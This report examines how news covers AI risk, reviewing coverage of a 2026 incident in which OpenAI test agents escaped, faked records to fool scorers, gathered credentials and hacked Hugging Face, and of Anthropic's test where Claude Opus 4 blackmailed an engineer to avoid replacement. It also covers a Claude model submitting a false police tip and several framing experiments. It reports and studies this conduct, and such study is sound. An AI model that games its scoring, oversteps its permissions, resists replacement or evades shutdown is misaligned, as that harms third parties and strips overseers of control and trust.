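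Little evidence supports the theory that the incident was a publicity stunt. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calls the theory ridiculous because OpenAI's models hacked a partner, the company failed to notice for days and law enforcement got involved. OpenAI also paused some of its training and now faces several official investigations, which is a lot to accept for publicity. The narrower complaint that OpenAI wrote its July statement to look good is more convincing. Heather Ceylan, security chief at the software company Box, said that OpenAI and Hugging Face both came out of the incident looking great.

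### Disputes about words

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the events, because people mean different things by "losing control". Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled, whereas Platformer writes that OpenAI lost control of them. Platformer uses the phrase in its everyday sense, as when someone loses control of a car and it does harm that nobody intended. In the experts' stricter sense, OpenAI did not lose control, because it stopped the agents once it understood what was happening. OpenAI describes "real loss of control" as something that more capable models could bring.

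Even in the strict sense, the record is not entirely reassuring. OpenAI removed the agents' access and rebuilt the storage system in early July, but by 8 July agents in the restarted tests had set up a new message board and were back on the internet. The correction had failed, though the staff who made it did not yet know what problem they were dealing with.

"Rogue" also has two meanings. The agents went rogue in the sense of acting outside instructions, but the evidence suggests they did not turn against people. METR found that whenever agents reasoned about faking their records, they were trying to fool the scoring program, not a human. Some did drift from their own tasks towards collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. That is closer to what safety researchers fear, but it too began with trying to pass a test. Headline writers have no room to explain which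 meaning they intend, and readers who have seen *The Terminator* will probably assume the agents turned against people.

"Misaligned" is more exact because it describes what the agents did without implying hostility. Nguyen and colleagues object that it places the fault in the model, which makes better training the remedy. They prefer "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of safeguards that a company can be held responsible for. But OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model. Better safeguards would not have changed that, and the next company to run such a model might have weaker ones.

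This is why many people find "human error" too weak. Poor precautions explain how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, grants that the AI was in some sense doing what it was told, but argues that people who play the incident down for that reason miss the point. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence.

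Lawyers, Guns & Money, a political blog, argues that OpenAI's negligence made the incident possible and that the agents' behaviour is still a warning. Both can be true, just as an owner who leaves a gate open is liable when their dog gets out and bites a neighbour, even though the dog did the biting. If anything, the warnings make OpenAI's position worse. *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026) is by a former member of OpenAI's board, and if its title is right, the company can't easily claim to have been surprised.

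The critics' worry about blame is still serious, because a company's legal liability may depend on what it intended. Hutchins pointed out that hacking a website is a crime only if done knowingly, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face. A story in which the model acts alone supports the defence that the company did not intend the attack. Only experiments on wording can show whether the word "rogue" also makes ordinary readers blame the company less.

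Talk of runaway AI does not always relieve companies of responsibility, however. Two days after OpenAI's statement, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to Nguyen and colleagues' timeline, OpenAI took nine days to find the last running copy of its model, which is a good argument for the bill.

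## What gets lost between a technical report and a headline?

The "rogue AI" headlines of July 2026 are not typical of AI news. Researchers who have analyzed thousands of articles find a lot of promotion and a fair amount of caution, but little about extinction. Their counts measure topics and tone, but they don't show whether a reporter left out the conditions of an experiment, which can also make a story alarming. That happened to some extent in 2025 coverage of a test in which an AI model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair.

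### How alarming is AI news?

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to judge the tone of articles from twelve English-language outlets, including the New York Times, China Daily and Al Jazeera. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used the language model GPT-4o to pick out the harms mentioned in news from six countries for *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), and from 27 countries for *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). For *Covering AI in Danish business* (2026), Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg read the articles themselves but looked only at AI in Danish companies. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) has the most recent figures, from the media-monitoring firm CARMA.

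| Study | Articles | Period | Coded by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 from 12 outlets in four regions | January 2022–September 2024 | Two language models | Negative: 33% in North America, 13–15% elsewhere |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 31,252 from 115 news sites | January 2022–October 2024 | GPT-4o | About 40% mention a harm |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 42,853 from 168 news sites | January 2022–October 2024 | GPT-4o | About 38% mention a harm |
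| Vestergaard and colleagues | 498 on AI in Danish companies | 2025 | Three journalists | 47% positive, 32% neutral, 21% negative |
| Sanchis | 6,006 from 500 outlets in 45 markets | January–June 2026 | CARMA | 47% optimistic, down from 57% in 2025 |

In the six-country study, another 27 per cent of articles described effects of AI without mentioning a harm, and a third described no effects at all. Among the US articles that mentioned harm, 37 per cent covered social, economic or environmental damage, 31 per cent covered malicious uses such as cyberattacks, and 20 per cent covered failures and dangers of the AI systems themselves, a category that includes both extinction and ordinary unreliability. Right-leaning outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind, while left-leaning ones wrote about how easily users could get around ChatGPT's guardrails.

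Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories in the 27-country study, ahead of only environmental harm. Of the objections to AI that Sanchis counted in early 2026, general ethical concerns made up 32 per cent and job losses came second with 13 per cent. Extinction is not among the eleven objections listed.

How promotional the coverage is seems to depend a lot on who is talking. Chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in Sanchis' sample and produced its most positive coverage. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three US dailies, found a generally cautious tone, which became more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites an older review of 30 studies, which found that coverage mostly evaluated AI positively and emphasized economics.

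North American papers look like an exception because a third of their AI articles were negative, but they may still have treated AI more gently than other subjects. Piper and Pearman also took 1,000 articles per region that were not mainly about AI, and 41 per cent of the North American ones were negative. This comparison is uncertain because their published instructions for judging tone are about how a story represents *AI*, and may not suit articles about something else. The gap between regions may also partly reflect press freedom, because China Daily is state-run.

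Piper and Pearman also describe North American coverage as unusually cautionary, but "cautionary" is much milder than "alarming". They counted an article as cautionary if a language model summed up its moral with words such as "trust", "fairness" or "responsibility", so a story praising a hospital for using AI responsibly could qualify.

None of these studies weights articles by readership. A dramatic story that millions of people read counts the same as an item in a trade magazine, so the public may see more alarm than the percentages suggest. The large academic studies also cover nothing after autumn 2024, and even CARMA's figures end just before the Hugging Face break-in.

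### Anthropic's blackmail test

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with a system card, the AI industry's name for a safety report on a new model. In one test, the model played an assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

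The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. According to Anthropic, it did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing the model's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Earlier Claude models had also resorted to blackmail, but less often.

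Anthropic deliberately designed this test so that Claude Opus 4 could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. According to the system card, such extreme behaviour doesn't seem to reflect a tendency "present in ordinary contexts".

The system card also describes the extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit". "Rare" refers to the model's behaviour across many tests, whereas 84 per cent is the rate within one scenario that Anthropic built to produce blackmail. Anthropic put "rare" in its summary and the percentage four pages later, so a reporter in a hurry could easily find one and miss the other.

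### What six outlets kept

The BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, doesn't mention testing, although the article's first sentence does. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* opens by saying that an AI model has the ability to blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use it". Entrepreneur went furthest with the headline *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You If You Try to Shut It Down* (Shibu, 2025).

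Other headlines were more restrained. Fortune's *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025) is in the past tense, so it describes something that happened rather than something the model generally does. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) describes only an ability. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) is the only one of the six that mentions the artificial setting.

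The table compares the full articles with Anthropic's account.

| Source | Invented setting | Restricted options | How often | Which models | Seen in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 84% in one version; rare overall | Opus 4; earlier models less often | No sign of it in ordinary contexts |
| BBC | Yes | Yes | "Sometimes"; "rare" | Opus 4, earlier models, other companies' models | Only that the model generally behaves safely |
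| Fox Business | Yes | Yes | 84% | Opus 4; earlier models less often | Not mentioned |
| Entrepreneur | Yes | Yes | 84%; "rare" | Opus 4, earlier models, other companies' models | Not mentioned |
| Fortune | Yes | Yes | In most runs | Opus 4 | Not mentioned |
| Axios | Yes | No | "On multiple occasions" | Opus 4 | Not mentioned |
| Semafor | Yes | No | Not mentioned | Opus 4 | Not mentioned |

The articles were more informative than their headlines. Anyone who read a whole article learned that the setting was fictional, and four of the six explained that the model had only two options. Fortune called the test "highly contrived".

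Nearly all of them left out Anthropic's statement that it had seen no sign of this tendency in ordinary contexts. Chatbot users would probably want to know this most, especially after reading a headline addressed to "you". Closing a chat window doesn't shut the model down, and the only person Claude had threatened was a fictional engineer. *Whistle-Blowing Models*, a commentary by the technology publisher O'Reilly, did address the point. Its writer did not believe that anyone had observed the behaviour "in the wild".

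Some of the omissions were smaller but harder to excuse. Apollo Research, an outside group, tested an early version of the model and found that it had tried to write self-propagating worms and leave hidden notes to future copies of itself. Axios quoted this finding but left out the end of Apollo's sentence, "though all these attempts would likely not have been effective in practice". Fox Business quoted Apollo on the model's unusual readiness to deceive without mentioning that Apollo had tested an early version. Anthropic thought most of Apollo's results were due to that version's excessive obedience to harmful instructions, which Anthropic later largely fixed.

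The Fox opening is also unusual in giving the model an emotional life, with the phrase "isn't afraid". *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* examined 18,032 AI articles published by 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. Of the 1,631 that focused on language models, 45.5 per cent presented the technology as something that acts, but only 8.8 per cent presented it as having a mind, and none attributed emotions to it. "Resorts to blackmail" is therefore fairly normal wording for a newspaper.

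### Drama that began in the laboratory

Unlike "rogue" in the Hugging Face story, "blackmail" was the developer's own word and appears in a section heading of the system card. Anthropic also invented the affair and the threatened replacement, so the plot didn't come from journalists either. Willison (2025), in *System Card*, recommended the document to anyone looking for "enjoyable hard science fiction".

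Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, also left out important conditions when he posted about the model on social media. He wrote that if Claude thought a user was doing something seriously immoral, such as faking data in a drug trial, it would contact the press or regulators, or try to lock the user out. He later deleted the post and explained that the behavior was "not possible in normal usage" and had appeared only in tests with unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions.

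The "if" in the researcher's original post was about the user's conduct, so readers could reasonably conclude that Claude was watching them for signs of fraud. BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities* (2025) kept that impression in its headline, although the article includes Bowman's correction. The headline is misleading, but the condition it leaves out was also missing from the original post.

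Something similar happened with the blackmail result. Aengus Lynch, another Anthropic researcher, posted that "we see blackmail across all frontier models", whatever goals the models had been given. The BBC and Entrepreneur both printed the remark. It left out how often the other models did this and what choices they had, and neither article added those details.

A safety team has its own reasons to make a finding vivid. Jan Leike, who led Anthropic's safety work, told Axios that it was becoming more obvious that "this work is very needed". That motive doesn't make the finding a publicity stunt. O'Reilly's commentary praised Anthropic for publishing results that most of its competitors would have preferred not to publicize, and the system card clearly states the test's limits for anyone who reads the relevant page.

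### The case for a dramatic headline

Lack of space was not the main reason headlines left out details. Semafor's seven-word headline mentions the simulation, while the BBC's eleven-word headline doesn't. Notebookcheck fit both the testing and the frequency into thirteen words: *Anthropic’s Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail in 84 percent of self-preservation tests*. Entrepreneur's headline was longer still, at fifteen words. Some details, such as the replacement system's values and the wording of the instructions, would not fit in any headline.

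A better defence is that the result was important. Car safety tests are staged too, and a journalist who learns that a fuel tank bursts in most of them should report it before anyone is hurt. A model that can send emails might one day face a real conflict between its instructions and someone's plan to replace it. Anthropic itself wrote that once-speculative concerns about misalignment were becoming more plausible.

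Too much reassurance can also mislead. The company described its own product's behaviour as "rare and difficult to elicit". BBC readers saw that description without the 84 per cent figure, so they could not have guessed how reliably one scenario produced blackmail. Readers need both the percentage and the setting. A headline such as "AI model chose blackmail in most runs of a staged test" would be correct and would still get attention. Explaining a claim that holds only under stated conditions is a separate problem, and it is harder in a conversation than in a headline.

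### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, a smaller Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information about a case and recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. The murder was real, but the model had invented the sighting. Anthropic had told it to make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

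The tip did little harm. It was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators, and police found no sign that the model had entered their systems without permission. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, more than ten weeks later, and informed the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", while Anthropic wrote that this and similar incidents had "minimal real-world impact".

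The same five details are very different in this case. The setting was real, although the model was there because of an automated Anthropic test, not a customer's request. The model also had other options, since it could have left the form alone or picked another page. The news reports name the model but give no rate, because they describe a single submission.

This clumsy message in a spam folder is better evidence of what AI systems do outside a laboratory than the blackmail test is. It shows that a model put false information into a public service and that its developer took more than two months to notice. The blackmail test shows that a model can do something more serious under pressure, but not how often such pressure arises.

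The event was also easier to put in a headline, because "Claude submits a false tip" is true without conditions, so a short version loses little. The Los Angeles Times ran an Associated Press report under a headline that plainly described what happened, and The Pulse of NH used a similarly plain one, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

Even here, a summary above the Los Angeles Times article gets one detail wrong. It links the tip to a wider concern about AI agents "acting beyond instructions", but Anthropic's instructions, which The Pulse of NH describes, had not ruled out submitting forms. They did forbid the model to log in, enter personal data or submit "anything destructive". It is debatable whether a false lead in a murder case counts as destructive, and a person given the same instructions would surely have known not to send one. Still, readers who see only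 the summary will think that the model broke a clear rule, when Anthropic had failed to write one that clearly covered the tip.

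## Does dramatic or humanlike wording change what readers believe?

In experiments dating back to at least 2020, replacing humanlike words with neutral ones hardly changed readers' opinions. Reading about serious dangers shifted them modestly. People who object to "rogue AI" headlines usually assume that such wording changes what readers think about the danger or about who is to blame, but none of the experiments tested the word "rogue".

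### The same articles in humanlike and neutral words

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test, in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, with 815 Americans who had no background in computer science. Each person answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, then answered more questions. The articles covered either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which choose what people see on Netflix or Amazon).

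The researchers edited the articles into two versions with the same content. In the humanlike version, readers read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do". In the neutral version, they read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The humanlike version also described a model that "performs a task", while the neutral version described people using the model to perform it.

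A fifth group read severe warnings in their original wording. These were excerpts from a report on catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's later research on models that blackmailed a fictional executive. This group served as a check that one reading session could change anyone's answers.

The table shows how far the average answer moved on three of the thirteen measures, each on a five-step scale.

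| Articles | Readers | AI is good for society | Safety testing works | People could lose control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, humanlike | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, neutral | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, humanlike | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, neutral | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Severe warnings | 97 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

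The humanlike and neutral versions had nearly the same effect. Hou and colleagues compared them using Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the data for both technologies, "no effect of wording" fit about 4 to 9 times better than an effect on twelve of the thirteen measures, which counts as moderate evidence. The result for the thirteenth, whether AI will teach children as well as human teachers do, was inconclusive.

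The study could easily have missed a true difference of 0.05 or 0.1 points in opinions of AI's effect on society. The published averages and p-values imply that the combined comparison had roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 points. The difference it found was about 0.03.

The Bayes factors also depend on how large an effect the researchers expected. Hou and colleagues treated an eighth of the scale as a small but meaningful effect. On a five-step scale that is half a point, which is larger than the effect of the severe warnings. When they halved the expected size as a check, the number of comparisons favouring "no effect" within the two technologies fell from 17 out of 26 to 5, and the rest were inconclusive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that humanlike wording has no large immediate effect, but weak evidence about whether it has a small one.

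The wording was also fairly mild. "Think" and "decide" are now common words for what software does, and readers may not notice them. A newspaper that says a model "isn't afraid" to blackmail people uses stronger wording than anything in the edited articles.

### What the severe warnings changed

People who read the warnings thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. They did not change their minds about whether AI will replace human workers, or about whether users or developers are responsible when AI causes harm.

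The warnings probably also made readers more worried about losing control of AI, although Hou and colleagues call that result inconclusive because agreement in the warnings group fell by only 0.14 points. They asked different questions before and after the reading, and the later ones were harder to agree with. An early question was whether AI can influence people's opinions, and a later one was whether humans might become unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement therefore fell in every group, but least among people who had read the warnings. They ended up more worried about losing control than the other readers, by about 0.2 points compared with those who had read about language models and 0.6 compared with those who had read about recommendation systems.

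The articles' content mattered more than whether they described models as "thinking". Agreement fell about twice as far among people who had read about recommendation systems as among those who had read about language models, whichever version they read. The articles on language models had just said that nobody fully understands these models, and one of the later questions was whether AI may act in ways that nobody fully understands.

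These results don't show that dramatic wording changes what readers believe. The warnings contained different facts from the other articles as well as stronger language, and no group read the same facts in calm prose, so the facts alone might have produced the effect.

Hou and colleagues also had participants describe a chatbot conversation in their own words before and after reading. People who had read the warnings used more humanlike language afterwards. The researchers call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor they report, 2.67, is below their own threshold of 3 for even moderate evidence.

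### Does humanlike wording shift the blame?

Nguyen and colleagues argued that words such as "rogue" and "misaligned" protect OpenAI by making the model look like the culprit. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) tested a milder version of this idea on 122 students at the University of South Carolina. The students read about a fictional chatbot, Dr. A.I., whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, it was a tool designed by a company, and the recommendation "was generated" by it.

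On a scale from 1 to 100, the students rated the AI's responsibility at an average of 50 in the first version and 49 in the second. The wording seemed to matter for students with little experience of AI, who blamed the AI more when it was described as the one acting (p = 0.032). That fits the idea that people who don't know how a system works are more open to a description of it as a person. But the result is modest and comes from a small group of students, more than half of whom rated their experience at about 10 or less out of 100.

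Petersen and Almor also report that students blamed the company less when the AI was described as the one acting. However, the company's average blame score was slightly higher in that version (72) than in the version that described the AI as a tool (69). The finding comes from a statistical model that also accounts for experience with AI, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The company got the most blame in both versions.

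An older experiment, reported in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, found a clearer effect. People held an AI system more responsible when the researchers described it as an artist in its own right than when they described it as a human artist's tool. Calling the AI an artist is a much bigger change than swapping a verb, because it removes the human from the main role.

Humanlike wording also seems to have little effect on trust in products. Inie and Druga (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people humanlike or neutral descriptions of invented AI products and found no overall difference in trust, although the type of product mattered somewhat.

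So the evidence that humanlike verbs make readers blame companies less is weak. But these experiments don't fully test the complaint about the Hugging Face coverage, which was partly about missing facts. The students in South Carolina learned in both versions that a company had built the chatbot and that families were preparing to sue the company. Readers of a short news item may never learn that OpenAI had removed safeguards or that its staff had dismissed an alarm. Leaving out those facts could affect blame much more than the choice between "the model attacked" and "the company's software attacked".

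### Progress or Pandora's box

Other experiments changed the overall framing, presenting AI mainly as a benefit or mainly as a danger. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes an experiment in a nationally representative survey in which people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. The experiment also varied the pictures, from virtual assistants to menacing film robots, but these had no effect on opinion.

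Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen reached a similar conclusion in *Framing affects support for the development of artificial intelligence in the United States* (*Science Communication*, 2025). Hou and colleagues cite it as a reason for giving their fifth group explicit warnings.

Good news about AI can also change people's opinions about policy. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) presented AI's environmental effects as either positive or negative to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. The positive message made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI-based technology.

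Making a danger sound closer had less effect. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of their 2,440 US participants that AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no forecast. According to the abstract, the three forecasts taken together increased concern about unemployment, but the earlier dates generally did not increase it more than the later ones. The forecasts did not change support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

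UC Merced's own news story about this experiment, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), misreported it in a familiar way. The story reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which contradicts the abstract. A picture caption also refers to an "AI-takeover timeline", but the participants had read about losing jobs, and nobody had asked them about a takeover.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

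Some critics worry less that people will believe extinction warnings than that the warnings will crowd out other concerns. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, because newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time. There is good evidence that biased decisions, fake pornographic images and misinformation are already hurting people, whereas extinction is speculative. If a parliamentary committee uses its one AI hearing of the year to discuss superintelligence, it can't use that hearing to examine software that wrongly rejects job applicants. Critics add that this suits technology companies, which would rather discuss the systems they might build one day than the faults of those they sell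 now.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this argument in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Participants saw five headlines with short opening texts about either the existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, while a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much impact they would have.

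The table shows how the ratings of people who saw the existential headlines differed from the control group's. An asterisk marks differences that remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
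| Immediate harms are likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction stories distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, in Study 2, and the change just missed statistical significance after correction (p = 0.051). This result was not replicated in Study 3, which was larger. The published figures from Study 3 are consistent with a fall of at most about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, half the Study 2 estimate. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

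This is strong evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or job losses a few minutes later. But a participant can rate both dangers 9 out of 10, whereas a newspaper editor with limited space has to choose which one to put on the front page.

The comparison with a control group also misses the most plausible form of distraction. People in that group read nothing, but in real life an extinction story often replaces another story. Suppose a newspaper prints an article about superintelligence instead of one about biased hiring software that would have raised a reader's concern about bias. The reader's concern stays the same, and a comparison with people who read nothing can't detect the missed increase.

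To learn whether extinction warnings take news space, research money or political attention away from other issues, researchers would have to count articles, hearings and grants before and after a burst of warnings and find out what these replaced. Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the web forum LessWrong, went further and said the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is a fair summary for individual readers' worries, but the experiments don't settle whether the warnings distract institutions such as parliaments.

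### An hour at Harvard

A public talk allows much more time for thought than a headline, and a survey at Harvard University in March 2026 gives some idea of how an hour of argument can affect beliefs. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Greg Kestin of Harvard then put questions and counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

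Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked audience members before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability bands. Of about 180 people present, 89 gave before and after answers that the researchers could match.

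The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent. But most people did not change their answer. Of the 89, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. A median can rise by a whole band when just a few people near the middle change their answers.

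Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none gave a higher estimate and 2 gave a lower one. Field's survey of AI experts also found little change after a short reading, although the experts liked Stuart Russell's excerpt about alignment best. People who already know the arguments presumably learn less from hearing them again. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when some listeners may have just realised how little they had known.

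The audience was very unusual. People had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and before Soares spoke, their median estimate was ten times the 5 per cent median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Ninety-three per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of US voters in 2023.

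The study also had no control group. Kestin and Soares calculate that the data fit a general upward shift 3,734 times better than an even chance of moving up or down. This makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show what caused the shift. Soares' arguments may have persuaded people. People may also have wanted to give the answer the speaker hoped for, even anonymously, or have picked up the mood of the room. A second audience that answered the same questions before and after a talk on another subject would have helped rule out some of these explanations. It would also have been better if neither of the two people on stage had written the paper.

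### One reading and months of news

Nearly all the shifts in these experiments are modest, though reasonable for one sitting. An hour or less of reading moved opinions by a few tenths of a point on a five-point scale, and an hour of live argument moved a receptive audience's average estimate by 6 percentage points. Campaigners who compare whole themes, as Trippenbach and colleagues did, are not testing whether one word works better than another.

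Researchers usually took these measurements immediately after people read the text, so the effects they found may fade within days. Small effects could also build up with repetition. Someone who reads "the AI decided" every day for a year sees such wording far more often than anyone in the experiment by Hou and colleagues, who say their results leave this possibility open.

Studies that follow opinion over time provide only indirect evidence. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, concludes that changes in the tone of news coverage influence how people feel about AI. That is plausible, but events can also change both tone and opinion. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would lead to more negative headlines and more worried readers even if the headlines themselves had no effect.

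In Pew's surveys, general concern about AI was no higher in 2026 than in 2023, despite three years of stories about extinction, blackmail and lost jobs. This is a reason to doubt that people grow steadily more worried as they see more alarming stories. The stories may still have had an effect, though, because promotional coverage and people's own experience of useful chatbots may have offset it.

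A direct test would be slow but simple. Researchers could send two groups the same AI news every week for six months, describing AI in human terms for one group and in neutral terms for the other. A third group would receive news about something else. All three groups would answer the same questions every month, and again some months after the news stopped.

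## Which warnings persuade people, and should that decide what is said?

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to compare short warnings about AI and choose the ones most likely to make them sign a petition or contact a politician. Warnings about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and warnings about extinction did worst. The researchers concluded that campaigners should start with jobs and children, even if they worry most about extinction. Other people who fear extinction want to say so outright, and some would prefer no mass campaign at all.

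### How the test ranked eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Every message appeared about 3,500 times in all.

This method, best–worst scaling (also known as MaxDiff), stops people from giving every message top marks, as they often do on rating scales. A simple way to score a message is:

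score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

A score of +1 means that people chose the message as best every time they saw it, and −1 means that they always chose it as worst. In the invented example below, 100 people each see the same four messages once. The last column gives the share of people who would sign a petition after reading only that message, which best–worst scaling doesn't measure. With no message, 10 per cent would sign.

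| Message about | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score | Would sign after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 50 | 10 | +0.40 | 30% |
| Children | 30 | 10 | +0.20 | 28% |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −0.10 | 25% |
| Extinction | 5 | 55 | −0.50 | 22% |

The extinction message scores far below the others, although it more than doubles the share who sign. The scores could be the same if none of the messages had any effect, or if all four put people off. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores add up to zero when all messages appear equally often. Some message therefore has to come out negative, however well it works. The test had no comparison group that saw no warning, so it can't show whether a warning about extinction has any effect.

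According to the paper's abstract, the extinction theme came last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message can greatly lower a theme's average. In the mental health theme, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that the average fell well below zero, while the other two messages averaged about zero. Different messages about extinction might also have done better, though perhaps not well enough to match the messages about jobs.

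People were also predicting their own behaviour, which they can be bad at. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a field trial run with the climate group Extinction Rebellion on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. People had said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them. On Facebook, urgent messages that told people what to do worked better, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. There is a similar puzzle in Trippenbach and colleagues' results. Jobs ranked first on a question about taking action, but focus group participants rarely connected the threat to their jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

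All four authors work for organisations with an interest in policy or campaigning. Trippenbach and Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, Bhambra is at the campaign agency Blue State, and Emslie is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They have a strategy to promote, but they do not dismiss the risk of extinction. In a footnote to readers in the AI safety community, they write that "we were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger".

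### Why would extinction come last?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

The first proposed explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of mortality makes people defend their self-esteem and their view of the world, so they dismiss the message. But warnings about weapons of mass destruction are also about mass death, and they did better than warnings about inequality, which needn't mention death. The deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots also drew far more interest than most AI news. If reminders of death were the main obstacle, these subjects should have done badly too.

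The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every month is 4,096 times larger after a year, and most people guess far too low. Someone who makes this mistake about AI may think dangerous systems are a long way off. This is plausible, but the warnings about jobs, which came first, also depend on AI improving quickly.

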